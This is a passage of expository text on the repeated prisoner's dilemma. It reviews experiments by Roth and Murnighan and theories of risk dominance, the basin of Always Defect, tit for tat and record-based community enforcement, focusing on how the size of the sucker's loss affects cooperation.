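In 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan ran the first experiment with a random ending. Subjects knew the probability that the game would continue after each round, which was 0.105, 0.5 or 0.895, giving average lengths of about 1.1, 2 and 9.5 rounds. Both g and ℓ were 0.5, so the threshold was 1/3 and cooperation could be an equilibrium only at the two higher probabilities. Because g and ℓ were equal, the minimum δ needed to deter defection was the same whether a partner played tit for tat or Grim.

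The subjects played against an experimenter using tit for tat, not against each other. Duffy and colleagues quote the original report as saying that subjects "were told that they played a programmed opponent" but not which strategy it followed. Roth and Murnighan wanted every subject to face the same behaviour, so that differences between subjects could not come from differences between their opponents.

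Murnighan and Roth (1983) used a similar method in a larger experiment, reported in *Expecting Continued Play in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. It had the same three continuation probabilities but twelve payoff tables, and the opponent played either tit for tat or Grim. This time the experimenters told subjects that they would face a different person in each of three sessions, although their opponent was again the experimenter.

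The table gives the percentage of subjects who cooperated in the first round.

| Experiment | Subjects | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 121 | 19.0 | 29.8 | 36.4 |
| 1983 | 252 | 17.8 | 37.5 | 29.1 |

In 1978 cooperation rose with δ, as the theory predicts, but only by 17 percentage points. If players always settled on the best equilibrium, the rate would have been 0 at the lowest δ and 100 per cent at the other two. Instead, almost a fifth of the subjects cooperated at the lowest δ, and nearly two thirds defected when the game was likely to last for many rounds.

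The 1983 results are harder to reconcile with the theory, because cooperation fell when δ rose from 0.5 to 0.895. The cooperation rates combine all twelve payoff tables, but this doesn't obviously explain the fall because, as Dal Bó notes, Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti proved that raising δ never shrinks the set of equilibrium payoffs in a given game. Murnighan and Roth still judged that models based on equilibrium predicted cooperation better than the alternatives they tested. In both experiments, subjects cooperated more on average when cooperation could be an equilibrium.

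Roth wrote in a 1995 review of the evidence that "the results remain equivocal". The effect of δ was modest in one experiment and inconsistent in the other, and features of the design made both results hard to interpret. Subjects competed for cash prizes instead of being paid according to their points. The best player in the 1978 experiment won 10 dollars, while in the 1983 experiment the player with the highest average score in each session won 40 dollars and the runner-up 20. Dal Bó objects in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2004), a revised version of the 2002 paper, that this turned the experiment into a constant-sum game, in which one subject can win only what another loses. Someone competing for a prize cares about finishing ahead of the other subjects, so g and δ no longer describe the incentive to cooperate.

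A rise in cooperation at a higher δ would also have been hard to interpret. A higher δ makes the game longer on average, and people might cooperate more in longer games even if they knew which round would be the last. To test whether length alone explains the rise, researchers need to compare games with random endings to games with a fixed number of rounds and the same expected length. Roth and Murnighan recognised the importance of this comparison in 1978 but did not run the fixed-length games.

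Inexperience may have mattered most. Subjects played only one supergame under each set of conditions, so they had little chance to learn whether cooperating earned them more. In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette used data from later experiments to estimate how often subjects would have cooperated with the 1978 payoffs if they had played more. In a first supergame, raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increases the estimated cooperation rate from 49 to 62 per cent, close to the rise Roth and Murnighan found. By the fifteenth supergame, the same change increases it from 20 to 81 per cent. These estimates come from other people's behaviour in other games, but they suggest that δ had a weak effect in 1978 because the subjects had so little practice.

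### Changing only the loss

Even a large effect of δ would not show that the loss is irrelevant. The 1978 experiment used a single payoff table, so it could not test whether the loss matters. A direct test has to vary S and keep T, R, P and δ the same.

In the running example, lowering S from 15 to 0 reduces Rapoport's K-index, so anyone who relies on it would expect less cooperation, but the threshold stays at 0.5. A fall in cooperation would be consistent with the folk theorem, because the players might have moved from one equilibrium to another. But it would count against the further assumption that players cooperate whenever an equilibrium permits it, which implies that changing ℓ should not affect how often people cooperate if g and δ stay fixed.

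## The view that the loss counts because the partner is uncertain

The threshold g/(1 + g) assumes that a player is sure the partner follows Grim. A shop owner is rarely that sure about a rival. The rival may see that high prices benefit them both and still open with a price cut, perhaps fearing that the owner will do the same. An owner who keeps to the agreement then loses a month's customers and gets nothing in return. The larger that loss, the more confident the owner has to be in the rival before keeping to the agreement.

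*Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Spagnolo, Blonski and Ockenfels, bases a theory of cooperation on this risk, and Dal Bó and Fréchette developed the theory further. The players are as selfish as in the standard theory and do not mind risk for its own sake, but they don't know which strategy their partner has chosen. Economists call this strategic uncertainty.

### Grim against Always Defect

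Suppose each player picks either Grim or Always Defect and keeps to it for the whole supergame. On the rescaled payoffs, the player can expect these totals:

| | Partner plays Grim | Partner plays Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Grim** | 1/(1 − δ) | −ℓ |
| **Player plays Always Defect** | 1 + g | 0 |

The loss occurs only once, because a Grim player who meets a defector stops cooperating after the first round.

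When δ is above g/(1 + g), Grim is the best reply to Grim and Always Defect is the best reply to Always Defect. Each round is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the choice between the two strategies is a coordination game, in which each player wants to match the other. Both would rather match on Grim, but only Always Defect protects a player from a loss if the partner chooses the other strategy.

Let p be the probability that the partner plays Grim. Then Grim is worth p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)ℓ on average, and Always Defect is worth p(1 + g). Grim is at least as good if

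pδ/(1 − δ) ≥ pg + (1 − p)ℓ.

Here δ/(1 − δ) is the average number of rounds after the first. The right side weights the gain by the chance that the partner cooperates and the loss by the chance that the partner defects. The loss affects the threshold unless p is 1, in which case it drops out and the standard threshold returns.

Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, solves this for the lowest δ at which a player with a given belief should choose Grim. On the rescaled payoffs, it is

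δ = [pg + (1 − p)ℓ] / [pg + (1 − p)ℓ + p].

When g is 1, raising ℓ from 1 to 8 raises this threshold from 0.53 to 0.65 for a player who is 90 per cent sure that the partner plays Grim rather than Always Defect, and from 0.67 to 0.90 for a player who thinks the two strategies equally likely.

### Risk dominance and the K-index

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance in 1988 as a way to choose between two equilibria. In a symmetric game with two strategies, the risk-dominant one is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to play either. Setting p at 1/2 in the condition above gives δ/(1 − δ) ≥ g + ℓ, or

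δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

When this holds, economists call cooperation risk dominant. Unless ℓ is 0, the threshold is higher than g/(1 + g), so for some values of δ cooperation is an equilibrium but Always Defect has the higher expected payoff at even odds.

The new threshold is closely related to Rapoport's index. Since K = 1/(1 + g + ℓ),

1 − K = (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

In the original payoffs, this threshold is (T − R + P − S)/(T − S), the sum of the greed and fear indices. Cooperation is therefore risk dominant if K is at least 1 − δ, the chance that the game ends after any given round. In the running example, K is 3/7, so the threshold for δ is 4/7, or about 0.57.

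Rapoport proposed K decades earlier, without this argument. The two measures rank payoff tables identically, so an experiment in which cooperation rises with K supports both the theory of fear and greed and the theory of strategic uncertainty. The two theories make different predictions for single encounters, where selfish players defect whatever they believe about the partner. If people who meet only once cooperate less as the loss grows, the comparison between Grim and Always Defect cannot explain why.

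In the 2001 first version of their paper, Spagnolo and Blonski found that Always Defect risk-dominates the cooperative equilibria for a significant subset of payoffs and values of δ. One of their examples was collusion between two firms that choose how much to produce. If the firms are identical, have no production costs and face a straight-line demand curve, and each chooses between half the monopoly output and the larger output it would produce without collusion, then g is 1 and ℓ is 1/2. Collusion is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.5, but it is risk dominant only when δ is at least 0.6.

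### The basin of Always Defect

Risk dominance sorts games into two groups, but it does not show how much doubt cooperation can survive. For that, Dal Bó and Fréchette used the value of p at which Grim and Always Defect are equally good. Solving the condition above for p gives

p = (1 − δ)ℓ / [1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)].

This probability is the basin of Always Defect. A player should cooperate if they think their partner is more likely than this to play Grim, and defect if they think it less likely. A basin of 1/2 puts the game on the risk-dominance threshold.

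The formula applies only when δ is at least g/(1 + g). Below that, defecting is better even against a partner who is certain to play Grim, so no belief can justify cooperation, and Dal Bó and Fréchette set the basin to 1. If g and ℓ were 1 and δ were 0.4, the formula would give 1.5, which is too large to be a probability.

The next table uses the running example with δ at 0.75, or four rounds on average, and changes only S.

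| S | ℓ | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Basin at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| −15 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| −330 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Two Grim players earn 4 each, and a player who always defects against Grim earns 2, so choosing Grim earns 2 more than always defecting if the partner also chooses Grim. If the partner always defects, choosing Grim earns ℓ less. The basin is therefore ℓ/(ℓ + 2), which is 1/3 when ℓ is 1 and 0.8 when ℓ is 8. Under the standard theory, the two games are equally favorable to cooperation because δ is well above 0.5 in both. But a player who is unsure what the partner will do should be much less willing to choose Grim when ℓ is 8, and subjects who played that game did cooperate very little.

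Even a loss of 8 does not rule out cooperation if the game is likely to last. Raising δ to 0.95, which makes the game last 20 rounds on average, cuts the basin from 0.8 to 0.31. Roger Myerson made the same comparison between tit for tat and Always Defect in 1991 and showed that the range of beliefs favouring Always Defect vanishes as δ approaches 1.

### Why the ratio of loss to gain is not enough

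In the donation game the ratio ℓ/g is always 1, but for a gift worth 3, raising the cost of giving from 1 to 2 raises both g and ℓ from 0.5 to 2. At a δ of 0.75, this increases the basin from 0.17 to 0.67, so cooperation is risk dominant at the lower cost but not at the higher one.

Games with very different ratios can also have the same basin. At a δ of 0.75, the basin is 1/3 when g and ℓ are both 1, when g is 1.5 and ℓ is 0.75, and when g is 0.2 and ℓ is 1.4, although the ratios of ℓ to g are 1, 1/2 and 7. The basin depends on how large the gain and the loss are compared with the cooperation the players can still expect, which the ratio leaves out.

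The sum g + ℓ is a better guide because it determines which side of the risk-dominance threshold a game is on, but it still doesn't determine the basin. If we swap the gain and the loss in the running example by setting T at 90 and S at −15, K and the risk-dominance threshold stay the same, but the basin changes at almost every δ.

| δ | Basin with g = 1, ℓ = 1/3 | Basin with g = 1/3, ℓ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
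| 0.40 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 0.57 (threshold) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

Above the threshold, moving weight from the gain to the loss enlarges the basin and makes cooperation more fragile, while below the threshold it shrinks the basin. The size of the basin is ℓ/[δ/(1 − δ) + ℓ − g]. Moving an amount x from g to ℓ adds x to the numerator and 2x to the denominator, which moves the fraction closer to 1/2 whether it starts above or below that value.

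The reason is the belief of the player who is undecided between cooperating and defecting. This player's belief that the partner will cooperate equals the size of the basin. If the basin is small, the player expects the partner to defect and worries mainly about the loss. If it is large, the player expects cooperation, so the gain from exploiting it matters more. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) compared a game with g = 1 and ℓ = 2 to one with g = 2 and ℓ = 1. They declined to predict which would produce more cooperation, because the answer depends on what players believe about each other and about how long the game will last.

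This also means that two reasonable measures of how favourable a game is can disagree: the size of the basin, and how far δ lies above the risk-dominance threshold, which depends only on g + ℓ. Dal Bó and Fréchette could not tell in their survey which measure predicts cooperation better, because the correlation between the two was −0.92 in the games experimenters had chosen.

### The axiomatic case

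Spagnolo and colleagues did not have to start from a player with even odds in mind. They set out conditions that any sensible rule for predicting cooperation should meet, and proved that only one rule meets them all. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, summarises the conditions:

- Rescaling all the payoffs, or adding a constant to them, makes no difference.
- A higher δ never makes cooperation less likely.
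- Cooperation disappears as S falls without limit.
- The rule adds up separate terms for R − P, T − R and P − S.
- T − R and P − S have the same weight.

The standard threshold fails the third condition because it doesn't change as S falls. Together, the first condition and the last two imply that the threshold can depend on the payoffs only through g + ℓ. When ℓ is 0, a player risks nothing by cooperating first, so the threshold should be the standard one, g/(1 + g). The only function of g + ℓ with that property is (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

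Most of these conditions are easy to accept, but the equal-weight condition comes close to assuming the point in dispute. It has the same effect as setting p at 1/2, and a reader who thinks that people care more about the loss than the gain, or the other way round, has no reason to accept it. The axioms show what follows if people weigh the two equally, but experiments are needed to test whether they do.

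Breitmoser has a different objection, that the axioms concern payoffs and do not identify any strategy people might be following. He looked for one and found that a new kind of equilibrium, in which players follow a strategy he calls Semi-Grim, becomes possible at exactly the same δ. These players are very likely to cooperate after mutual cooperation and unlikely to after mutual defection. If only one of them cooperated, each cooperates next with the same intermediate probability.

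The threshold comes from the requirement that each player be indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whatever the partner does in that round. Let a, b and d be the partner's chances of cooperating after two, one and no players cooperated. Facing a partner who cooperates instead of defecting is worth 1 + g + ℓ to a player who defects: 1 + g at once, and ℓ through the partner's greater readiness to cooperate next time. Cooperating with a cooperator costs g and raises the partner's next chance of cooperating from b to a. Cooperating with a defector costs ℓ and raises it from d to b. Indifference therefore requires

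g = δ(a − b)(1 + g + ℓ) and ℓ = δ(b − d)(1 + g + ℓ).

Adding the two equations gives g + ℓ = δ(a − d)(1 + g + ℓ). Since a − d is at most 1, δ must be at least (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

In Breitmoser's equilibrium, each player knows the other's strategy. The loss still matters because both players randomise, so either can end up cooperating alone. A sharp rise in cooperation at the risk-dominance threshold would therefore not prove that uncertainty about the partner's strategy is the cause.

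### Why even odds?

A player who knows nothing about the partner might reasonably treat the two strategies as equally likely. Harsanyi and Selten's argument, which Spagnolo and Blonski apply to the repeated game, is a little more careful. The player reasons that the partner will choose Grim if the partner's own belief is above the basin. Not knowing that belief, the player treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the basin is 1/3, the player puts the chance of Grim at 2/3, twice what is needed to make cooperating worthwhile. If the basin is 0.8, the player puts the chance at only 0.2 and defects. The player therefore chooses Grim whenever the basin is below 1/2, which is the same threshold as with even odds.

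Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory gives priority to an equilibrium that is better for both players over one that is merely safer. Mutual cooperation is better for both whenever it is an equilibrium, so they would not have used risk dominance here, and the loss would be irrelevant. Spagnolo and Blonski point out that Harsanyi and Selten disagreed about this priority, and that Harsanyi reversed it in a 1995 theory.

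Players may also have good reason to hold a different belief. Andres argues that talking before they play makes people more confident, but not certain, that the other will cooperate, and suggests a belief of 0.9 as an example. The loss should then still matter, but less than it does between strangers.

Someone who has played twenty supergames has also learned from experience how often partners open with cooperation, and does not need a principle for reasoning from ignorance. For such players, the basin is more useful than the risk-dominance threshold because it does not assume any particular belief. It can also be read as a description of learning, which is where the name comes from. If people meet new partners at random and move towards whichever strategy has earned more, Grim spreads when the share playing it starts above the basin, and Always Defect takes over when that share starts below.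 In the game with g at 1 and δ at 0.75, the股share needed for cooperation to spread is a third of the population when ℓ is 1 and four fifths when ℓ is 8. Dal Bó and Fréchette note that a few early encounters could lead groups that start close to the dividing line to very different outcomes.

Predicting cooperation from this theory requires measuring or assuming people's starting beliefs. If those beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a basin of 1/3 implies that two thirds of people will cooperate, but other distributions can give different shares.

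### Why only two strategies?

A repeated game has infinitely many strategies, and a partner need not follow either of these two. Restricting the analysis to two strategies is partly necessary. Spagnolo and Blonski explain that Harsanyi and Selten's general method adjusts beliefs along a continuous path from one equilibrium to another, and that this path may not exist in infinite games. Dal Bó and Fréchette add that many strategies produce the same actions as long as both players cooperate, which makes it impossible to rank them.

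Using Grim to represent cooperation is easier to defend. Grim is the least risky cooperative strategy against Always Defect, so if it is not risk dominant, no other cooperative strategy is. Tit for tat would give the same result, because it also cooperates in every round with a cooperator and defects against Always Defect after the first round.

The two-strategy game's more important omission is strategies that defect first but will cooperate if the partner does. Suspicious tit for tat defects first and then copies the partner's last move. Dal Bó and Fréchette report estimates that it accounts for up to 14 per cent of play in some treatments. A Grim player who meets it loses ℓ in the first round but gains 1 + g in the second, when Grim defects and the partner copies Grim's earlier cooperation. With g and ℓ at 1 and δ at 0.75, Grim earns 0.5 per match on average against this partner, and Always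 Defect earns nothing. A first-round defection is therefore less harmful to the Grim player than the two-strategy game implies if the partner may be playing suspicious tit for tat rather than Always Defect.

Backhaus and Breitmoser (2021), in *Inequity Aversion and Limited Foresight in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed 12 experiments and found three types of player, whom they call defectors, cautious cooperators and strong cooperators. Each type's strategy was much the same across experiments, but the share of players of each type varied with the payoffs and δ. This fits the idea that payoffs change how many people choose each of a few fixed strategies, though there seem to be three strategies rather than two.

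Cooperators who are more forgiving than Grim risk more. Against a partner who always defects, a player who waits for a second defection before retaliating loses ℓ twice, and the partner gets 1 + g twice. A player who retaliates for two rounds and then cooperates again loses ℓ every third round. The table gives the basin of Always Defect against each strategy when g and ℓ are both 1.

| Cooperative strategy | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.9 |
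|---|---|---|
| Grim or tit for tat | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Defect for good after a second defection | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Defect for two rounds, then cooperate again | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 |

At a δ of 0.75, being slow to punish turns cooperation from a fairly safe choice into a poor one, because the defector profits more and the cooperator loses more. At 0.9, the odds still favour cooperating even if a player overlooks one defection. Spagnolo and Blonski conclude that, in general, the less risky cooperation is, the more forgiving players can be. A larger loss should then affect how many people cooperate, and also make those who still do quicker to punish and slower to forgive.

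## The view that it matters whether the loss exceeds the gain

A larger loss makes cooperation riskier for a player who doubts the partner. But it also gives players more reason to defect on defectors, and many ways of sustaining cooperation depend on their willingness to do so. Theorists who study tit for tat, or large groups of strangers, therefore compare the loss with the gain. In several of their models, cooperation can last only if the loss ℓ is larger than the gain g, so raising the loss can help.

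Suppose a share x of the other players cooperate. On the rescaled payoffs, defecting earns g more than cooperating against a cooperator and ℓ more against a defector. On average it earns an extra

xg + (1 − x)ℓ.

The extra payoff from defecting is always positive, but it shrinks as cooperation spreads if ℓ exceeds g and grows if g exceeds ℓ. In the running example, where g is 1 and ℓ is 1/3, defecting earns an extra 1/3 when nobody else cooperates and an extra 1 when everybody else does. If g and ℓ are swapped, defecting earns an extra 1 when nobody else cooperates and an extra 1/3 when everybody else does. In the donation game, where g equals ℓ, the extra payoff is constant.

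### Two kinds of dilemma

Economists say that cooperation has strategic complementarity when ℓ exceeds g, and strategic substitutability when g exceeds ℓ. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) uses Avinash Dixit's terms and calls the dilemma "defensive" in the first case, where the stronger reason to defect is that the partner may defect too, and "offensive" in the second, where the stronger reason is that the partner may cooperate.

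Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, give the example of animals that mob a predator. Joining is always risky, but much less so when others join too, so the loss exceeds the gain.

Competing firms can face either kind of dilemma. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them nothing, and each charges 10 or 8. Every customer goes to the cheaper shop, or picks one at random if the prices are equal. Per customer, each shop earns 5 if both charge 10 and 4 if both charge 8. If only one charges 8, it earns 8 and the other earns nothing. Undercutting a shop that charges 10 gains 3, and failing to match a shop that charges 8 loses 4, so the loss exceeds the gain. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, note that this is true of any two prices that produce a prisoner's dilemma. When firms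 choose how much to produce instead, the gain exceeds the loss if extra output brings in less revenue the more the rival produces, as with the two firms described earlier, where g is 1 and ℓ is 1/2.

Whether the loss exceeds the gain matters for anyone who tries to reciprocate. If it does, defecting improves a player's payoff more against defectors, whom a reciprocator wants to punish, than against cooperators, whom a reciprocator wants to reward. If the gain is larger, defecting improves the payoff more against cooperators.

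### Tit for tat and the cost of making peace

Against a partner who plays tit for tat, two alternatives to steady cooperation need checking. One is to defect in every round. This earns 1 + g in the first round and nothing afterwards, as it does against Grim, so it is unprofitable if δ is at least g/(1 + g).

The other is to defect once and then make peace. The player gains g in the first round. In the second, the partner retaliates while the player cooperates, so the player gets −ℓ instead of 1. From the third round on, both cooperate again. The detour therefore brings in g now and costs 1 + ℓ a round later, if there is another round. It is unprofitable if δ(1 + ℓ) is at least g, or

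δ ≥ g/(1 + ℓ).

A player who does not benefit from one detour does not benefit from repeating it. Tit for tat by both players is therefore a Nash equilibrium if δ is at least the larger of g/(1 + g) and g/(1 + ℓ). The size of the loss affects this threshold only when ℓ is smaller than g, because the threshold is then g/(1 + ℓ), which falls as ℓ grows.

The table changes only S in the running example and adds the risk-dominance threshold for comparison.

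| S | ℓ | g/(1 + g) | g/(1 + ℓ) | Lowest δ for tit for tat | Risk-dominance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| −15 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| −60 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Lowering S from 15 to −15 reduces the minimum δ at which tit for tat is an equilibrium from 0.75 to 0.5, but raises the risk-dominance threshold from 0.57 to 0.67. Under tit for tat, unlike Grim, a defector can restore cooperation, but only by accepting S for a round. For example, a shop that undercuts its rival one month can restore cooperation only by keeping its own price high the next month, while the rival takes its customers. The more the shop loses that month, the less attractive the original price cut is.

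If g exceeds ℓ by 1 or more, g/(1 + ℓ) is at least 1, so no δ below 1 is high enough. These are the games that fail the condition 2R > T + S.

A larger loss lets players use a more forgiving strategy than Grim at a lower δ. It does not make cooperation possible where it was impossible before, because Grim already works at δ = g/(1 + g). The argument assumes that each player knows the other follows tit for tat, and it establishes only a Nash equilibrium, not a subgame-perfect one. If players doubt each other, the larger loss may discourage them from cooperating at the start more than it discourages them from cheating later.

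### Strangers who see a partner's record

Grim and tit for tat work because the same two people meet again. A trader who deals with a different stranger every time cannot retaliate, so somebody else has to. Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, asked whether a large community can sustain cooperation this way. Players meet a new partner in each round and see what that partner has done before, but not what the partner's own partners did. They therefore cannot tell whether a past defection was cheating or punishment for cheating.

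Defecting therefore costs a player the same future earnings, F, whoever the current partner is. The player prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if F is more than g, and prefers to defect on a defector if F is less than ℓ. Reciprocity needs both, so

g < F < ℓ,

and this is possible only if the loss exceeds the gain. Punishing a defector has to be worthwhile without making it worthwhile to exploit a cooperator, and when both leave the same mark on the record, only the immediate payoffs can separate them.

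Celiktemur (2011), in *Micro Theory Reading Group*, a set of slides on Takahashi's paper, gives the conditions for a version of Grim in which two players cooperate only if neither has ever defected. A first defection then costs 1 in every later round, so F is δ/(1 − δ), and the condition becomes

g/(1 + g) < δ < ℓ/(1 + ℓ).

With g at 1 and ℓ at 3, δ must lie between 0.5 and 0.75 for cooperation to last. The lower limit is the usual one. The upper limit exists because a very patient player would rather lose 3 by cooperating with a defector than spoil a clean record, so defectors would go unpunished. Theorists avoid the upper limit by dividing the rounds into separate series, each with its own record. If there are three series, a defection affects only every third round, and a δ of 0.9 works like one of 0.73. This way, cooperation can last at any δ above g(1 + ℓ)/[(1 + g)ℓ], which is 2/3 in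 this example.

These results apply to strict equilibria, in which every player strictly prefers the move the strategy prescribes. When g is at least ℓ, the only strict equilibrium is for everyone always to defect. Takahashi also found a non-strict kind of equilibrium that can sustain cooperation for any g and ℓ, provided δ is at least the larger of g/(1 + g) and ℓ/(1 + ℓ). In it, players are always indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Later partners cancel out any gain from defecting by cooperating less often with the defector, and they cooperate more often with someone who has just given something up by cooperating.

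It is hard to know how much weight to give this second result, because indifferent players have no reason to treat good and bad records differently and do so only because the equilibrium requires it. Clark and colleagues make the same criticism of older theories in which people help those with a good image.

Even here, whether ℓ exceeds g decides what happens after a disturbance. According to Celiktemur's slides, if some players defect by mistake, cooperation recovers fully when the loss is larger, dies out when the gain is larger, and stays at its new level when they are equal. A little algebra shows why. If a share p of moves are cooperative, average earnings are p − p(1 − p)(ℓ − g). The equilibrium promises players p on average, and makes up any shortfall by having partners treat them better later. In the next round the share of cooperative moves therefore changes by

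[(1 − δ)/δ] × p(1 − p)(ℓ − g),

which has the same sign as ℓ − g.

### A few people who never respond to incentives

Everyone in Takahashi's model maximises their own earnings. Heller and Mohlin add a small number of players who follow fixed rules regardless of their earnings, such as tossing a coin before each move. The other players are extremely patient. Before each meeting, a player sees k moves drawn at random from the partner's whole history and responds only to the number of defections among them.

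If a few people defect habitually, a partner with more defections on record is more likely to defect again, so players can no longer be indifferent between cooperating and defecting whatever record they see. When the gain exceeds the loss, the best partners to defect on are those likely to cooperate, which means those with good records. Partners therefore defect less often on people with bad records, so someone who always defects does better than anyone who sometimes cooperates. Heller and Mohlin prove that Always Defect is the only equilibrium in this case, however many past moves players see.

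When the loss exceeds the gain and players see k of their partner's past moves, where k is at least two, everyone can cooperate, in essentially only one way. Players cooperate with a partner who shows no defections and defect on one who shows two or more. When they see exactly one defection, some defect and some cooperate. This mix is needed because, if nobody punished a single defection, a player could cheat now and then with little risk that anyone would see two. But each defection would provoke about k more if everybody punished it, and defection would spread through the population.

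In one of their examples, g is 1, ℓ is 3, k is 2, and the unresponsive people toss coins. A player who sees one defection can infer that the partner has a 1/3 chance of being a coin-tosser, and so a 1/6 chance of defecting. Defecting against this partner raises the player's expected payoff by 3 × 1/6 + 1 × 5/6, or 4/3. But the defection will appear in the samples of two later partners on average, and each one who defects in response will lower the player's payoff by 4, from 1 to −3. If one player in six responds this way, the expected reduction is 2 × 1/6 × 4, which is also 4/3. Players who see one defection are therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting, as the equilibrium requires.

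The condition on g and ℓ depends on what people can see.

| What players see of a partner's past meetings | Condition for full cooperation |
|---|---|
| The partner's move in one meeting | g < ℓ and g < 1 |
| The partner's moves in two or more | g < ℓ |
| Whether both players cooperated, in two or more | g < (1 + ℓ)/2 |
| Both players' moves, in two or more | g < (1 + ℓ)/2 |
| The partner's moves against cooperators only, in two or more | None |

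The third row describes a market in which outsiders can learn that a deal went wrong but not whose fault it was. To deter a player from defecting to gain g, later partners must defect against that player often enough to make the player lose g, and the player loses 1 + ℓ each time they do. If g is more than half of 1 + ℓ, each defection must provoke, on average, more than half a defection against the culprit. The victim's record looks just as bad, so later partners defect against the victim equally often. Each defection therefore leads to more than one new defection, and cooperation breaks down.

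The last row is unusual because players cooperate best when they know less. If nobody can see how a partner behaved towards defectors, punishing a defector does not harm the punisher's record, and it no longer matters whether the loss exceeds the gain.

In the running example, g is 1 and ℓ is 1/3, so cooperation is possible only in the last row. If S fell from 15 to −30, ℓ would rise to 4/3, and everyone could cooperate in every row but the first. A larger loss helps in every row that has a condition, except where the requirement that g < 1 prevents cooperation.

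Some of these results depend on players being almost infinitely patient and responding only to the sample they observe. Heller and Mohlin also analyse a conventional repeated game, in which players discount the future and may take their own past into account. Full cooperation is still impossible when the gain g exceeds the loss ℓ, but they conjecture that partial cooperation may survive. When ℓ is at least g and players observe two or more moves, they show that full cooperation can last if the discount factor δ is above ℓ/(1 + ℓ). That threshold rises with ℓ, so although full cooperation requires a loss at least as large as the gain, a larger loss also means that players must be more patient to sustain it.

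### Records that contain mistakes

The records in Clark and colleagues' 2021 model contain errors, but the model has no unresponsive people. Players leave at random, and newcomers with blank records replace them. Partners see each other's records, so each knows what the other will do. The main results apply when lives are long and errors are rare.

If a record can depend only on the player's own moves, g ≥ ℓ again leaves Always Defect as the only strict equilibrium. Here, though, ℓ > g is not always enough. Clark and colleagues also require that two partners never settle for an outcome when another equilibrium of their meeting would be better for both. Cooperation can then approach 100 per cent if, in addition to ℓ > g, either

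g < 1 or ℓ > g + g²,

and otherwise nobody cooperates. With g at 0.9, ℓ only has to exceed 0.9. With g at 1.1 it has to exceed 2.31, and with g at 1.5 it has to exceed 3.75.

Errors cause the extra difficulty. Some people who always meant to cooperate end up with bad records. Everyone who meets them defects and gets a defection on their own record, so bad records spread. When g is 1 or more, some players have to stop this by cooperating even with known defectors. In the equilibrium that Clark and colleagues construct, these "supercooperators" are one recorded defection away from losing all future cooperation, so they have the most to lose. Players with cleaner records have less to lose and still punish, as long as ℓ is large enough. Supercooperators must make up less than 1/(1 + g) of the population, because a lifelong defector earns 1 + g from each one and would otherwise earn at least as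 much as from steady mutual cooperation.

Their 2020 paper looks at a simpler rule. A player's record turns bad for good after a set number of recorded defections, and two players cooperate only if both records are good. This works only if g is below ℓ/(1 + ℓ), which is stricter than g < ℓ. The loss also limits how much cooperation there can be. Let μ be the share of players with good records, and take someone whose record will turn bad at the next defection. In each round this player meets a good partner with probability μ, earns 1 and carries on, or else meets a bad one and has to defect. The record is therefore worth μ + μ² + μ³ and so on, or μ/(1 − μ). If that were more than ℓ, the player would cooperate with the bad partner to save the record, and the punishment would fail. So μ can be at most

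ℓ/(1 + ℓ).

So at most half the population has a good record when ℓ is 1, and at most 90 per cent when ℓ is 9. Under this rule, a larger loss raises the highest level of cooperation the population can sustain.

These conditions disappear if records also show what each partner did, because people can then tell a punisher from a cheat. Clark and colleagues compare eBay, where users can't see how a seller's earlier partners behaved, with Airbnb, where users can look up the feedback a partner left about others. Heller and Mohlin still need g < (1 + ℓ)/2 when players see both moves. Their players see private random samples and have to guess what the partner will do, while players in Clark and colleagues' model don't have to guess.

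The conditions also no longer apply if people can punish without defecting. For example, either player might be able to walk away from a meeting, leaving both with less than they would get from mutual cooperation. Nobody is tempted to walk away from a cooperator, so walking away need not be recorded as an offence, and cooperation can last whatever the sizes of g and ℓ. The comparison of loss with gain matters most where people have to deal with whomever they meet and can punish only by defecting.

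Population size also affects cooperation. In a finite group, people can sustain cooperation without any records if everyone who suffers a defection starts defecting on others, because the defections eventually reach whoever cheated first. But Heller and Mohlin, citing the economist Glenn Ellison, point out that this fails in a large population if even one person defects regardless of what others do.

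### What a test of the boundary would need

To test whether people behave differently on either side of ℓ = g, an experimenter would have to match strangers at random, show them only their partners' own past moves, and lower S until the loss exceeds the gain while keeping T, R, P and δ fixed. Cooperation should rise if these theories are right and fall if doubt about the partner matters more. Heller and Mohlin suggest groups of at least ten subjects for testing their predictions.

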